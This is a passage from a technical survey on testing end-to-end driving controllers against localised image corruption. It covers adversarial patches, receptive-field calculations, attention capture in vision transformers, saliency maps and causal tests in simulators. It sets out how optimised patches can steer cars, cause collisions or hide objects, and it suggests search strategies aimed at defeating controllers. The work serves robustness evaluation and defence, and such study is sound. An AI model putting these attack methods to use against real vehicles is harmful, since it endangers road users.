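Wong and colleagues also tried to steer cars out of their lanes. At first every patch failed, even though the patches changed the path the network planned. On a straight road, TCP's network planned a path to the left, but the car kept going straight because TCP's GPS rule overrode it.

The researchers then switched the rule off, and the same patch made the car leave its lane. They estimate that the rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

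NEAT has a similar rule, but even when the researchers switched it off, the car still turned right, probably because of its PID controller. The patch had only weakened the right turn planned by the network. When the researchers also replaced the planned direction with a constant one, the car left its lane. The PID controller can therefore pass on a steering error, but the patch's error was probably too weak or too brief.

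A tester who looked only at the network would have predicted lane departures that didn't happen. The rules protect against only some errors, though. A GPS target can show that the car is heading the wrong way, but it didn't prevent the needless stops and can't show whether a pedestrian is in the way.

Wong and colleagues used the network's weights to optimise their patches, but not the rules or the PID controller. A search that included both might find a patch that keeps the planned path just inside a rule's limit while moving the car towards the edge of the lane. An evaluator usually has the complete software and should try this before concluding that the rules make the controller safe. Bayesian search suits this task because it doesn't need gradients through the rules.

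The four planners in *Off the Rails* have no such check after the network. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest adding one that tests the chosen path against the geometry of the scene. This check would need reliable information about where the obstacles are, and the patch might corrupt that information too if it came from the same camera images.

### Knowledge of the model and place in the frame

A patch optimised for one network often loses its effect on another. Bouzidi and colleagues tested transfer using faint noise across a whole camera view, not patches. Noise optimised for one of the GTRS planners had some effect on the others, which share much of its design, but almost none transferred between GTRS and DiffusionDrive. Sato and colleagues found an average transfer rate of 63% between three versions of OpenPilot's lane detector. Some of Boloor and colleagues' dark lines disrupted both of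 the CARLA controllers, even though one was trained by imitation learning and the other by reinforcement learning. Simple shapes may transfer better than finely tuned textures, but no one has compared the two directly on these controllers.

An evaluator should therefore run a new search for each version of a controller. Replaying patches that defeated older versions is quick and can reveal a fault, but a pass may only mean that the patches no longer match the network. The four NAVSIM planners and the CARLA entries don't represent vision-language-action models. Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues (2026) attacked two of those models in *ReasonBreak*, but they corrupted only the text input, so their results don't bear on localised image corruption.

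There is less evidence about which parts of the image are most vulnerable. Bouzidi and colleagues compared the front and side cameras, again using faint noise over an entire view. Noise in the front camera raised the collision rates of the three GTRS planners from 11–15% to 37–54%, while noise in either side camera raised them to 17–25%. DiffusionDrive's collision rate rose from 0.9% to 44% with noise in the front camera and to 41% with noise in either side camera.

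The front camera may matter more to the GTRS planners, but the noise in the front view also covered about twice the area of the noise in either side view. The software crops the side images before joining all three, so the front view fills about half of the combined image and each side view a quarter. A fairer test would use patches of equal size in each view.

None of these driving experiments put an optimised patch in a fixed, irrelevant corner of the frame, which would be the most direct test of the fault. An evaluator could do this by dividing the frame into tiles, as in a sweep, and searching for the worst pattern in each tile with the same number of steps. At 10 to 15 minutes per search, 120 tiles would take 20 to 30 hours. The resulting sensitivity map would show the effect of the worst pattern found in each tile instead of a standard black square or smear. The evaluator could then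 test the worst tiles in closed loop, with a random pattern in the same place for comparison.

### Are these patches too unrealistic to matter?

A common objection is that nobody will meet such a patch by accident. Most of these searches used detailed knowledge of the network, and small mismatches can make a patch fail. Wong and colleagues' patch failed when they didn't allow for the simulator's lighting during the search. In the successful tests, they also switched off the lighting effects on the patch, so its colours stayed more constant than they would on a real road. Sato and colleagues did not drive a real car over a real patch. A 13.6% collision rate with an optimised patch is therefore a very poor estimate of how often a car will crash in ordinary traffic.

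A single reproducible crash in simulation refutes the claim that no small patch can crash the simulated controller, even though the objection is right about frequency. The crash also gives engineers a specific failure to investigate, even if no one ever prints the patch.

Some harmful patterns are simple. The dark lines in CARLA had no fine texture, and a coarse grid search over 375 pairs of parallel lines found some that caused collisions on the right turn. Patterns that are this easy to find may not be very rare among real skid marks and tar seams. Even a rare one could matter to a large fleet. If one road mark in a million caused a crash, a fleet that passed ten million marks a day would have ten crashes a day.

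An evaluator can make the search more realistic by restricting it to patterns that occur by accident. For example, the search could choose among photographs of real mud and adjust only their position, rotation and opacity, rather than setting every pixel freely. If it finds a crash, the evaluator can vary those settings at random around the harmful values and count how many of the variations also cause a crash. If most do, the failure is worth testing with real mud on a closed track. A failure that disappears when the mud moves by two pixels is unlikely to happen on the road.

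## Checking which pixels can reach the steering command

Sweeps and searches show where a corruption changes the steering, but not why. To find the cause, a tester can start with the network's connections, because a pixel with no path to the output can't affect it, however that pixel is corrupted. For a convolutional network, the tester can work out these paths by hand from the filter sizes and strides alone.

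### Working backwards through the layers

Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the size of a unit's receptive field, the set of input pixels that can affect it. The formula starts from one unit of the last convolutional layer and works back to the image. If the unit depends on a region r positions wide in the output of layer l, the region in that layer's input has width

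rₗ₋₁ = sₗ · rₗ + (kₗ − sₗ)

where k is the filter width and s the stride. The r filter positions start s pixels apart, so they span s(r − 1) pixels plus the width of one filter. For DAVE-2, starting with r = 1, the formula gives:

| Layer | Filter width | Stride | Width of the region in the layer's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 5 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Convolution 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Convolution 3 | 5 | 2 | 13 |
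| Convolution 2 | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| Convolution 1 | 5 | 2 | 61 |

Each of the 18 units in the last convolutional layer therefore depends on a square of 61 by 61 pixels. The strides multiply to 8, so the square moves 8 pixels to the right from one unit to the next. Counting from zero, unit u covers columns 8u to 8u + 60, and every unit covers rows 0 to 60.

The input has 66 rows and 200 columns, but the bottom five rows and the last three columns (9% of the input) reach none of the units in the final map. The first convolution uses most of these pixels, but later filters leave out the resulting values because they have no room for another step. An input of 61 by 197 pixels would produce a final map of the same size and use every pixel.

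The number of units that a patch can affect depends on where it is. For a patch 10 pixels wide that lies at least partly above the bottom five rows:

| Position of the patch | Columns | Units it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Left edge | 0–9 | 2 of 18 |
| Centre | 95–104 | 9 of 18 |
| Right edge | 190–199 | 1 of 18 |

A tester has to redo the calculation for each version of a network and each input size. *AI based Algorithms of Path Planning, Navigation and Control* (2021) describes a similar network without the fifth convolution. Its last map has 3 by 20 units that each depend on 45 by 45 pixels, but the same rows and columns still go unused. If DAVE-2's convolutions received the Passat's 800 by 264 pixel crop at full size, the last map would have 26 by 93 units, each depending on less than 2% of the input instead of 28%.

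Many networks also use padding, a border of extra values (usually zeros) that stops the maps from shrinking. *Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) explains that a 3 by 3 filter uses an interior pixel nine times as it slides across the image. It uses a corner pixel only once without padding, and four times with a one-pixel border of zeros. Padding therefore helps the edges of the image reach the output, but it can also cause faults. In a traffic-light detector, the researchers found a horizontal band where padding had distorted the feature maps. A clearly visible light in the band got a detection score of only 7%, but shifting the image up or down made the same light easy to detect.

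### Routes outside the convolutions

Cropping can make corruption in a corner of the camera image harmless by removing that corner before the image reaches the controller. Bojarski and colleagues sent DAVE-2 a wide rectangle from below the horizon, so a smear confined to the sky could not directly affect the steering. In *Imitation Learning for Vision-based Lane Keeping Assistance* (2017), the software crops 35% of the image from the top and 15% from the bottom, partly to remove the sky and the bonnet.

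But the cropped-out part of the image can still affect the steering command indirectly. If the camera sets its exposure from the whole frame, a bright light in the sky can darken the road. Normalisation can also let a change in some pixels alter the values of distant ones, because the lane-keeping software subtracts each image's mean brightness and divides by its standard deviation. If the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 40, a lane line with a brightness of 180 gets a value of 2. A black patch over 2% of an otherwise similar image lowers the mean to 98 and raises the standard deviation to 42, so the line's value falls to 1.95 even if the patch is far from the line.

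This software crops the image before normalising it, so mud in the cropped-out rows doesn't change the mean. It would if the software normalised first. The DAVE-2 calculation above assumes that normalisation uses fixed constants. If it used statistics from each image instead, even the unused rows and columns could slightly affect the steering.

A patch that reaches few units can still have a large effect, because the layers after the convolutions determine how strongly each position affects the steering. The patch at the left edge can change only 128 of the 1,152 values that DAVE-2's first dense layer receives (18 positions with 64 channels each), but the design doesn't keep the weights on those values small. If the weights for the two leftmost positions were ten times as large as those in the centre, the edge patch could move the steering about twice as far as the central one, assuming that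 each affected value changed by the same amount.

Some networks use average pooling, which averages the last map over all positions before the dense layers. With 18 positions, each would have a weight of one eighteenth. This limits the weight of a corrupted region, but not the size of its values. If all the values in a channel are normally about 1 and a patch raises two of them to 50, the average rises to about 6.4.

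In a transformer with ordinary self-attention, the receptive field covers the whole input from the first attention layer onward, so calculating it rules out only the pixels that the software crops out. How much a corrupted patch contributes depends on the attention weights.

Deep convolutional networks are often similar in this respect. Araujo and colleagues calculate receptive fields of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2, two widely used image networks. On an input as small as DAVE-2's, the receptive field of even the leftmost unit in ResNet-50's last feature map would cover every pixel.

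### Pixels that reach the output but hardly matter

The calculation gives the theoretical receptive field, which includes every pixel with a route to the unit. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, or how fast the output changes when the pixel changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the part of the theoretical field where this influence isn't negligible. However, *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (2017) uses "effective receptive field" for the theoretical one.

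Pixels near the centre usually have more influence because they have more routes to the unit. In DAVE-2, the corner pixel of a unit's 61 by 61 square has one route through the filter positions, while the centre pixel has 41 × 41 = 1,681. With random weights, as at the start of training, the contributions of different routes partly cancel, so the typical influence grows with the square root of the number of routes. The centre pixel therefore has about 41 times the corner pixel's influence.

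For n layers with filters of width k and a stride of 1, Luo and colleagues show that the influence roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of

√(n(k² − 1)/12)

when all the weights are equal. With five layers of 3 by 3 filters, the theoretical field is 11 pixels wide and two standard deviations on either side of the centre span 7.3 pixels, or 66% of it. With 20 layers, the theoretical field is 41 pixels wide, but the same measure gives 14.6 pixels, or 36%. Deeper networks see more of the image, but concentrate on a smaller share of what they see.

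Training can enlarge the effective field. When the researchers trained a network to label the parts of street scenes, its effective field grew from about 100 pixels across to about 150. A circle of that size still covers only 7% of the network's theoretical field, which was 505 by 505 pixels.

A tester still can't ignore the other 93%. The derivative only describes the effect of tiny changes, and the researchers' results are mostly averages over many inputs. Mud can change a pixel by 100 brightness levels, and an adversarial patch can exploit whatever influence the outer pixels have. In DAVE-2, the squares also overlap, so a pixel at the edge of one unit's square may be near the centre of another's. However, pixels at the left edge of the image are at the edge of every square that contains them. Before training, DAVE-2 would probably react least to corruption near the image borders, but its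 dense layers can learn to give those positions more weight.

### Small patches in optical flow networks

Optical flow networks estimate how each part of the image moves between two frames. Ranjan, Janai and colleagues (*Attacking Optical Flow*, 2019) optimised round patches to reverse the estimated direction of motion. They tested the patches on recorded driving scenes, pasting each at the same place in both frames, like a sticker on the windscreen. In one example, a patch covering 0.53% of the image disturbed the estimate over about half of the image.

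The effect depended heavily on the network. The table gives the average error, in pixels, between the estimated and true motion.

| Network | Clean | Patch of 0.1% | Patch of 0.5% | Patch of 2.1% | Patch of 4.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNetC | 14.6 | 29.1 | 40.3 | 82.4 | 95.3 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.9 | 17.0 | 24.4 | 38.6 | 59.6 |
| SpyNet | 20.3 | 20.6 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
| PWC-Net | 11.0 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.9 | 12.5 |

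The errors extended beyond the patch. In another test, FlowNetC's average error was 86.1 pixels, and leaving out the area under the patch lowered it only to 80.7.

Ranjan and colleagues suspected that FlowNetC and FlowNet2 were vulnerable to patches because of their encoder-decoder design, which compresses the image into a small map and then expands it again. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks*, Schrodi, Saikia and Brox (2021) found a counterexample in FlowNetS, which has the same basic design. A patch covering 2.1% of the image raised its error only from 14.3 to 17.4 pixels, even at the worst position.

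They also found that the earlier tests had scaled the images for FlowNetC and FlowNet2 differently from the training images. With the correct scaling, the error with a 2.1% patch in the worst position fell from 94.5 to 52.7 pixels in FlowNetC and from 27.6 to 12.4 in FlowNet2. FlowNet2's error without a patch was 10.1 pixels, so most of its apparent weakness came from the scaling. A tester who makes a similar preprocessing mistake could wrongly conclude that a driving controller is vulnerable to patches.

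FlowNetC was still vulnerable, and Schrodi and colleagues traced the cause to its correlation layer, which FlowNetS lacks. This layer compares features from the two frames to find where each part of the image has moved. The optimised patches contained repeated patterns, which match equally well in several places. Each feature entering the layer has a receptive field of only 31 by 31 pixels, so many features inside a patch 102 pixels wide are computed from the pattern alone. Later layers then spread the false matches across the image.

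To test this explanation, the researchers ran FlowNetC with a random patch and saved its internal features. They then put an optimised patch in the same place and swapped in the saved features, one part of the network at a time. Replacing the output of the correlation layer cut the error from 26.0 to 12.7 pixels. Replacing the features that bypass that layer didn't help. The same method could locate a fault inside a driving controller by measuring the change in steering.

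A disc of black and white stripes, made without optimisation, also disrupted FlowNetC. Covering 2.1% of the image, it raised the error from 11.5 pixels to 23.4 at a typical position and 46.1 at the worst. The researchers then enlarged the receptive field before the correlation layer to 103 pixels, and the error at the worst position fell to 13.1 pixels. They had also changed the training, which could explain part of the improvement, but a comparison of several versions showed that larger receptive fields generally helped. However, versions with 5 by 5 filters did worse than versions with 3 by 3 filters and slightly smaller receptive fields.

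In the opposite experiment, they replaced the early layers of RAFT, a more robust network, with those of FlowNetC and removed the separate layers that supply context. The worst error with the striped disc rose from 8.7 to 19.1 pixels. *Detection Defenses* (2023) later found a similar difference with optimised patches in an example scene. RAFT and two other recent networks recognised the patch as a static object, while FlowNetC's estimate got worse across the whole image.

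A wider receptive field lets a patch affect more features, but here it made the network more robust because each feature also took in the patch's surroundings. Some defences use small receptive fields to limit how many features a patch can corrupt. Which approach works better depends on how the later layers process the corrupted features.

None of these networks was driving a car. In a 2019 press release, *Color patch could throw self-driving vehicles off track*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems called the risk to cars on the road "extremely low". Its researchers didn't know whether manufacturers used such networks, but they had warned the major carmakers several months earlier.

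### What the check can rule out

If a pixel has no route to the output, changing it cannot affect the steering. A tester can check the calculation by filling the pixels it marks as unreachable with random values and running the controller again. The output should stay the same, apart from any randomness in the controller. Any other change means the calculation missed a route, perhaps through normalisation. The test should start from the full camera frame, because another program, such as one that detects traffic lights, may use the part that the steering network never receives.

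A zero derivative on one frame isn't enough to show that a pixel can't reach the steering command. Many networks use units that output zero when their input is negative, and these units can block a route on one frame and leave it open on the next. Alsallakh and colleagues avoid this problem by setting every weight to one and counting the routes.

The check can't show how the controller will respond to changes in pixels that reach the output. For example, the background of the image could reach PilotNet's output, but shifting it had relatively little effect in tests reported in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers*. A crash also depends on how the error develops during driving. A patch that reaches one unit could steadily steer the car towards parked cars, while one that reaches nine units could cause brief errors that cancel out.

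Background changes may have had a much larger effect shortly before a public demonstration in Las Vegas in 2017. According to *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), PilotNet's car failed to stay in its lane after the organisers changed the fencing and banners around the course. A change from rain to sun had already made the driving worse, so the fencing and banners may not have been the only cause. The team retrained PilotNet with different lighting and trackside objects, and the car then drove well throughout the demonstration. Retraining changes a network's weights but not its receptive fields, so the same pixels could reach the output before and after retraining.

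## Checking where the network attends

With ordinary self-attention, every patch of the image can affect the output, so tracing the receptive field rules out very little. A tester might look instead at a map of the network's attention. If the car crashes with mud in the bottom left corner of the image and the map has a bright spot there, the mud looks like the cause. How well the map supports that conclusion depends partly on what it shows, because researchers use "attention" for three different things.

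Attention weights are the numbers that self-attention uses to combine the image patches. A saliency map estimates afterwards which pixels most influenced the output. The network never uses this map, and different methods can produce different maps from the same frame. Even if a saliency map resembles a recording of where a person looks, it doesn't show that the network uses information about the road as a person does.

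### How one patch can capture the weights

Self-attention computes three vectors from each patch: a query, a key and a value. The score zᵢⱼ measures how well the query of patch i matches the key of patch j. A function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, which multiply the values in the weighted sum:

αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zᵢₖ)

The exponential can give one patch most of the weight. Suppose an image has 100 patches, and one scores 5 while the rest score 0. Since e⁵ is about 148, that patch receives 148/(148 + 99), or 60% of the weight. Plain averaging would give it 1%. With a score of 10, it would receive 99.6%.

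A corrupted patch that takes a large share of the attention weight adds its own content and leaves less weight for the road. Suppose every clean patch has a value of 1, so the clean output is 1. If the corrupted patch has a value of 0 and takes 60% of the weight, the output falls to 0.4. But a corrupted patch with 1% of the weight can cause the same fall if its value is −59, while one with 60% of the weight and a value of 1 leaves the output at 1. The weights alone therefore can't show which patch caused an error.

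### Corrupted patches in image classifiers

Transformers seem to resist natural corruption better than convolutional networks do, but they seem to resist adversarial patches less well. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained pairs of similar-sized networks in the same way, so that training differences would not explain the results. Each photograph had 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. They corrupted some of these patches with either 15 kinds of natural corruption at the highest severity or optimised adversarial patterns. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong.

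| Corrupted patches | Share of the image | ResNet50 (convolutional) | DeiT-small (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 natural | 16% | 3.7% | 1.8% |
| 96 natural | 49% | 18.2% | 7.4% |
| 1 adversarial | 0.5% | 30.6% | 61.5% |
| 2 adversarial | 1% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Maps of the transformers' attention suggested a reason. Naturally corrupted patches received little weight, while adversarial patches drew weight away from the main object. To test this, Gu and colleagues divided the attention scores by a constant before the softmax, which made the transformers harder to fool. In the example with 100 patches, halving the scores cuts the corrupted patch's share of attention from 60% to 11%. They also tested a network that uses the same kind of patches but has no self-attention. A single adversarial patch fooled it in 31% of cases, about as often as it fooled ResNet50. That network differs from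 a transformer in other ways too, so changing the scores is the better test of attention's role.

Adversarial patches fooled the convolutional networks most often when placed near the centre of the image, even when the main object was in a corner. Position made little difference with the transformers. This is relevant to dirt in a corner of a camera frame, because a patch there could be as dangerous to a transformer as one in the middle, although the experiment did not involve driving.

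Adversarial patches were also sensitive to how they lined up with the transformer's grid. When the researchers moved finished patches by one pixel, the patches fooled DeiT-small in only 0.3% of cases. Moving them by 16 pixels, which lined them up with the grid again, raised this to 8.4%. Exact alignment isn't essential, although *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) describes it as a strict requirement. Patches that Gu and colleagues optimised at random positions still fooled DeiT-small in 47.9% of cases. On the road, alignment changes as the car approaches a mark on the surface but stays the same for the whole drive if the mark is dirt on the lens.

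Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, put a patch in the top left corner of the image and searched for patterns that drew the network's attention weights to it. With a patch covering 0.5% of the image, the accuracy of a transformer called ViT-B fell from 85% to 0.1%. ResNet50, attacked with an ordinary search, fell from 80.6% to 49%. In a version of ViT-B that takes larger images, a patch covering 0.17% of the image reduced accuracy to 1.9%. Another transformer did better, keeping an accuracy of about 40%.

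One patch can capture the attention weights of nearly all the others because of how the queries and keys are arranged. In the examples that Lovisotto and colleagues show, the queries lie close together and the keys form a separate group, so moving one key towards the queries raises its score with most of them at once. Training can also make the scores much more sensitive to a change in the patch. In the first layer of ViT-B, the query and key weights could multiply a vector's length by at most 0.8 before training and by at most 61 afterwards.

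An ordinary gradient search can miss this weakness. Changes in the attention weights typically contributed only about a twentieth as much to the gradient as changes in the values, so the search mostly adjusted the patch's values. Against the version of ViT-B that takes larger images, it reduced accuracy only to 13.2%. Testers looking for patches that disrupt a transformer-based controller should therefore try rewarding high attention scores as well as steering errors.

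The same attack made an object detector miss objects far from the patch. Lovisotto and colleagues tested four versions of DETR, which combines a convolutional network with a transformer. A patch near the top left corner, covering less than 0.64% of the image, reduced the average precision of the most affected version from 54.4% to 2.1% and that of the least affected from 53% to 21%. These figures leave out detections mostly covered by the patch. Against the most affected version, a patch optimized only to capture the weights in the first attention layer worked just as well, so capturing attention can be enough to hide objects elsewhere in the image.

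These experiments used everyday photographs. Gu and colleagues also found that a patch optimised for one image rarely worked on another. A car's view changes with every frame, so a patch that disrupts a classifier on one photograph may have no lasting effect on steering.

### A controller that drives from ten patches

Tang, Nguyen and Ha tested self-attention in a driving controller, though only in the CarRacing game. Their controller in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* cuts the 96 by 96 pixel image into 529 overlapping patches, each 7 by 7 pixels. For each patch, it computes softmax weights over all the patches, which sum to one, and then adds up the weight each patch receives. It passes the positions of the ten patches with the highest totals, but not their contents, to a recurrent network of 16 units, which drives the car.

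The choice of ten patches gives no useful gradient, so the researchers trained the controller with an evolutionary algorithm, which tries many variations and moves towards those with the highest scores. The controller has only 3,667 trainable parameters.

The researchers tested the controller on three altered versions of the game without training it further. In one, black bars down both sides of the window covered 15% of its width in total. In another, a red blob sat ahead and to one side of the car, where it would hide little of the track. The blob kept its position relative to the car, like dirt on a lens. In the third, the road and grass had different colours, which is not a localised corruption.

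The table compares the paper's controller with three others, giving the average score and standard deviation over 100 runs. The world model drives from a compressed description of the image that it learned by reconstructing game frames. The genetic algorithm trained a network of the same design end to end for driving. PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, trained a convolutional network.

| Controller | Original game | Side bars | Blob | Colour change |
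|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 901 ± 37 | 166 ± 137 | 446 ± 299 | 655 ± 353 |
| Genetic algorithm | 859 ± 79 | 675 ± 254 | 833 ± 135 | 442 ± 362 |
| PPO | 865 ± 159 | 615 ± 217 | 855 ± 172 | 505 ± 464 |
| Ten-patch controller | 914 ± 15 | 900 ± 35 | 898 ± 53 | 866 ± 112 |

The blob is the closest test to a small corrupted area of the image, and it barely affected two of the controllers without a bottleneck: PPO lost 10 points and the genetic algorithm lost 26, and both differences could be due to chance. A controller evidently doesn't need to select ten patches to ignore a blob. The side bars are better evidence that the bottleneck helps, because the ten-patch controller lost 14 points while the other three lost between 184 and 735.

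The scores measure progress along the track, not crash rates. If a run lasts all 1,000 frames, a score of 166 means the car reached about 27% of the track tiles. The car could have left the track or driven slowly. The researchers tested only one trained controller of each type and acknowledge that their changes suited attention-based methods.

### Why the bottleneck can make things worse

The ten-patch controller failed when the distraction received more votes than the road. When the researchers added a false lane beside the real one, the car crossed over and drove on it. But a false lane fails the content criterion, so it isn't a task-irrelevant change. When they replaced the grass with online videos, the car stopped while the selected patches were on a cat with a white belly.

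Replacing the background with random noise was even more harmful. The controller selected only patches of noise, and its average score fell to −58. The researchers then trained new controllers in the noisy game. Those that selected 5, 10 and 20 patches scored 452, 577 and 660, but they still selected only noise. They probably inferred where the road was from the area without patches. Someone looking at the attention map could have wrongly concluded that the road had no effect on the driving.

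The bottleneck keeps only the ten patches with the most votes. The black bars have few features, and in normal play the controller gave such patches almost no votes. But each distracting patch that reaches the top ten displaces a useful one. The driving network then receives the distracting patch's position but not its contents, so it can't distinguish a cat from the edge of the road.

Even a small region could fill all ten places, because a square of 12 by 12 pixels covers 1.6% of the image but overlaps at least 16 of the controller's patches when it is away from the edges. The plain red blob didn't have much effect, but a square of noise might. Moving one around the grass would test this more directly than replacing the whole background.

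In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha replaced the grass with each of four still pictures in turn. The original ten-patch controller's score fell from 901 to between −107 and −56. They then added another attention layer, which computes its weights from the previous driving action and the changes between frames. The new controller scored between 171 and 661 with the pictures, a large improvement for most of them, but its score in the original game was lower, at 801.

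### When attention shifts to the background

A similar failure can happen in a controller without a bottleneck. Shi, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning*, trained a lane-following controller in Duckietown, a simulator with small roads and toy-like surroundings. They trained it on a map with an empty background, then tested it on nine others. On two of these, at a left turn surrounded by grass and a lake, the highlighted area gradually moved from the white edge line to the grass and lake, and the car got stuck. The researchers call this "attention shift".

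Their maps came from a separate network trained to keep as little of the image as possible without changing the controller's actions. It minimised

½‖π(k · x) − π(x)‖² + α‖k‖₁

where x is the frame, π(x) is the controller's action, k is the mask, and α sets the penalty for keeping more of the image. A value of 1 in k keeps a pixel and a value of 0 blacks it out.

The researchers also drove the car using only the masked frames. The car earned more reward than with full frames on every map but one, which suggests that the background had been disturbing the controller. The exception was one of the maps with the lake, where the mask kept parts of the background and lost the edge line, so it was unlikely to help.

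Shi and colleagues also tested the same controller with many different masks. They measured how much of the lane markings each mask kept and how much of the background it removed. On four maps, the product of these two measures accounted for 50% to 76% of the variation in reward. The amount of background removed accounted for less than 9% on its own, so removing the background helps little if the mask also removes the lane markings.

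It is less clear that the shift caused the car to get stuck. The car may have turned the wrong way first, bringing the lake into the middle of its view. To find out, a tester could start the car just before the turn, replace the lake and grass with the plain background from training, and leave the lane markings unchanged. If the car then gets round the bend, the scenery was at least part of the cause. This would still test the effect of an unfamiliar scene rather than a small corruption of the image.

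In *Depth Matters* (2025), Clement, Farsang and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from a small real car. Just before a controller that used only colour images crashed on a bend, its saliency map was spread across the road ahead rather than concentrated on the turn. The researchers suggest that this contributed to the crash. They could check this by hiding the turn in the recorded frames. If the steering hardly changes, the controller probably wasn't using the turn.

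Clement and colleagues also took four controllers that had completed the track and added noise to the whole camera image. Only one completed the track with the noise, and its saliency maps changed the least. But the noise could have disturbed both the maps and the steering, without one causing the other.

### The rear-view mirror in Gran Turismo

A highlighted region may affect a controller even if the task doesn't require it. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024) trained a controller to race alone against the clock. It used a 64-by-64-pixel image and measurements such as the car's speed. On each of three tracks, it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players.

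Saliency maps for the steering highlighted distant features on straights and the nearby kerbs in tight bends. The researchers compare this with where human racing drivers look. But the maps also highlighted the rear-view mirror at the top of the image, which a driver alone on the track has little reason to use. The researchers think the controller used the mirror to locate the car, since the track never changed.

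They then trained new controllers with the mirror blacked out. On the Monza track, these still consistently beat the best human time, so the mirror wasn't necessary for that level of performance. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if mud covered the mirror region while the original controller was driving, because the new controllers had learned to do without it. Testing that would require blacking out the mirror for the original controller, without retraining it, and repeating the lap.

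Vasco and colleagues ran a more general test of this kind. They blacked out randomly chosen pixels in every frame, and the controllers consistently completed laps with up to 10% of the image missing. Blacking out the pixels highlighted by the saliency map did much more harm, although these made up only about 5% of the image, so the highlighted pixels mattered to the driving.

That result doesn't show that the mirror was responsible, because the highlighted pixels also included the kerbs, which any driver needs to see. The highlighted pixels may also have formed clusters, and a corrupted cluster can hide an object that would stay visible if the same number of corrupted pixels were scattered. A fairer comparison would corrupt clusters of the same size and shape in places the map didn't highlight.

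### Testing whether the highlighted region is the cause

Kim and Canny (2017), in *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, describe a steering network that computes an attention weight for each of 200 positions in the image. They grouped the areas highlighted by these weights into blobs, blacked out each blob in turn and measured how much less accurate the steering became. On two sets of recorded drives, 62% and 58% of the blobs turned out to be spurious, so a tester can't conclude that a corner of the image affected the steering just because it was highlighted.

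The method could also miss the fault. If mud is making the steering worse, hiding it may improve accuracy, so a filter that checks only for a loss of accuracy could discard the mud as harmless. It is better to record how much the steering changes, in which direction, and whether the result is closer to the right action.

Testing one blob at a time can also miss real causes. If the left and right lane lines each provide enough information, hiding one may have no effect, while hiding both makes the network fail. The test can also make an irrelevant blob look like a cause, because the network may react to the black fill itself. Kim and Canny used recorded frames, so their results don't show whether the car would have recovered from an error.

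A highlighted corner is therefore a hypothesis to test by driving. In a simulator, where the tester can control every pixel, the test could go as follows:

1. Repeat the crashing run from the same starting point to see how often the car crashes.
2. Restore the clean pixels in the highlighted corner, leave any other corruption in place, and drive again.
3. Put the corruption only in that corner and drive again.
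4. Corrupt a region of the same size that the map didn't highlight, as a comparison.
5. Repeat all of this from several starting points and with different fills.

Suppose the car crashes in 18 of 20 runs with mud in several places, in 2 of 20 with the corner restored, and in 17 of 20 with mud only in the corner. Then the mud in the corner is almost certainly the main cause. If restoring the corner makes no difference, the tester should look elsewhere, even if the map is bright in the corner. Crashes may also require mud in two places at once, in which case restoring either place would prevent them. With a real car, the tester can clean part of the lens or, if a second, clean camera provides the same view, restore that part of the image in software.

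In a transformer, the tester can also check whether the mud changed the steering by drawing too much attention weight. The tester runs the controller on the muddy frame but substitutes the attention weights saved from a clean version of the same frame, as Schrodi and colleagues did with an optical flow network. If the steering returns to normal, the change in weights was probably responsible. In the earlier example, the swap would raise the output from 0.4 to 0.99 for the patch that had taken 60% of the weight. For the patch with a value of −59, the output would stay at 0.4, because the patch's value caused the drop.

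## Checking whether the corrupted frame is out of distribution

Comparing drives with and without the mud can show that one dirty corner caused a crash, but not why the network steered as it did. A common explanation is that the muddy frame was out of distribution, meaning that frames like it were absent or very rare in the training data.

That definition is hard to apply when 99% of the pixels are ordinary. No two camera frames are identical, so every new frame differs from the training data in some way. Looking at regions of the frame is more useful. A region may contain something that never appeared in training, or something familiar in an unusual place. Familiar regions may also appear in a combination absent from training.

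To check one region of a corrupted frame, a tester can compare it with the same region in every training frame and record the distance to the closest match. Doing the same for clean frames left out of training shows which distances are normal. If a muddy corner is further from its closest match than 99.9% of clean corners are from theirs, it is clearly unfamiliar. Lambertenghi and colleagues had 292,000 frames from 150 drives for the Passat's network and kept 20% for validation, which is plenty for this comparison. The tester should leave out whole drives, because neighbouring frames from the same drive are nearly identical and would make the normal distances look too small.

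### Why clean frames don't settle the response

Suppose a very simple controller sets the steering angle on a straight road to

s = c + b·v

where v is the brightness of a corner that shows the bonnet, and training chooses b and c. If v is 0.2 in every training frame and the right angle is zero, training only requires that c + 0.2b = 0. The values b = 0 and c = 0 satisfy this, and so do b = 50 and c = −10. Both versions drive identically on clean frames. If a black patch lowers v to 0, the first still steers straight but the second steers 10 degrees to one side. More clean frames can't reveal the difference, however many there are.

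Real training usually produces smaller responses, because it starts from small random weights and often penalises large ones. DAVE-2 also applies the same convolutional filters across the whole image, so a patch in the corner activates filters trained on road edges elsewhere. But training on clean frames does little to determine how its dense layers respond to an edge in a corner that never contained one.

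### Three explanations for a crash

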